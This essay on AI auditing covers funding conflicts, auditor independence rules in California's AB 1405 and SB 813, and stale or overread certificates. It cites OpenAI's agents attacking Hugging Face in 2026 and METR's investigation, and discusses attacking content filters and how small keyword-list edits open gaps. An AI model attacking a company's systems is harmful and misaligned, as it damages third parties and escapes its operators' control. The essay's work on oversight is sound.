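Auditors often depend on the companies they examine. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisation METR investigated their behaviour. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. METR also analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as the attackers. None of this shows that the findings were biased. But METR might not have been able to afford the work without the credits, so OpenAI could have made the inquiry much harder by withholding them.

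Illinois and California both forbid making an auditor's pay depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but auditors still have reason to want repeat business. Suppose an audit costs £50,000 a year and a client who would otherwise have stayed for five more years leaves after a critical report. Even with a fixed fee for each audit, the auditor loses £250,000 in future fees by reporting honestly.

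California considered a stronger rule. An earlier version of AB 1405, published by CalMatters, barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a client only during the audit, though it also bans interests that would impair their independence. Another remedy is for customers to pay for the audit. If 25 banks that use the same filter split the £50,000, each would pay £2,000, and the maker wouldn't choose the auditor.

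There may also be too few good auditors. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a register without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. Her concern is reasonable, because a registration number doesn't show that an auditor can attack a filter well. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the state to develop criteria for competence and procedures for withdrawing an auditor's designation.

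The shortage also makes independence harder, because many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies or soon will. One author of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, who may be good at finding their rivals' weaknesses but also have a stake in the result.

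Even a good audit soon goes out of date. If the bank updates its rule file every week, an annual audit covers a version that is in use for one week in 52. Under the Common Criteria, the maker describes each change and its likely effects, and only major changes need a new evaluation. This would work for many software updates, but it is risky for filters because deleting one word from a keyword list may look minor and still open a large gap. It would be better to rerun the regression tests after every update and repeat the attack at fixed intervals.

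Buyers may also read a certificate as a guarantee. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002. The requirements assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile, and covered only accidental or casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it was little evidence of whether the system could withstand a determined attacker on the internet.

Under California's SB 813, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it doesn't settle the case. This should discourage vendors from treating a certificate as protection from liability, though buyers may never read the statute. Printing the test result on the certificate would help more. A bank could use a result such as "Filter 2.3, rule file 41: a tester with one account reached 3 of 20 goals within 500 messages each" to decide whether to buy the filter.
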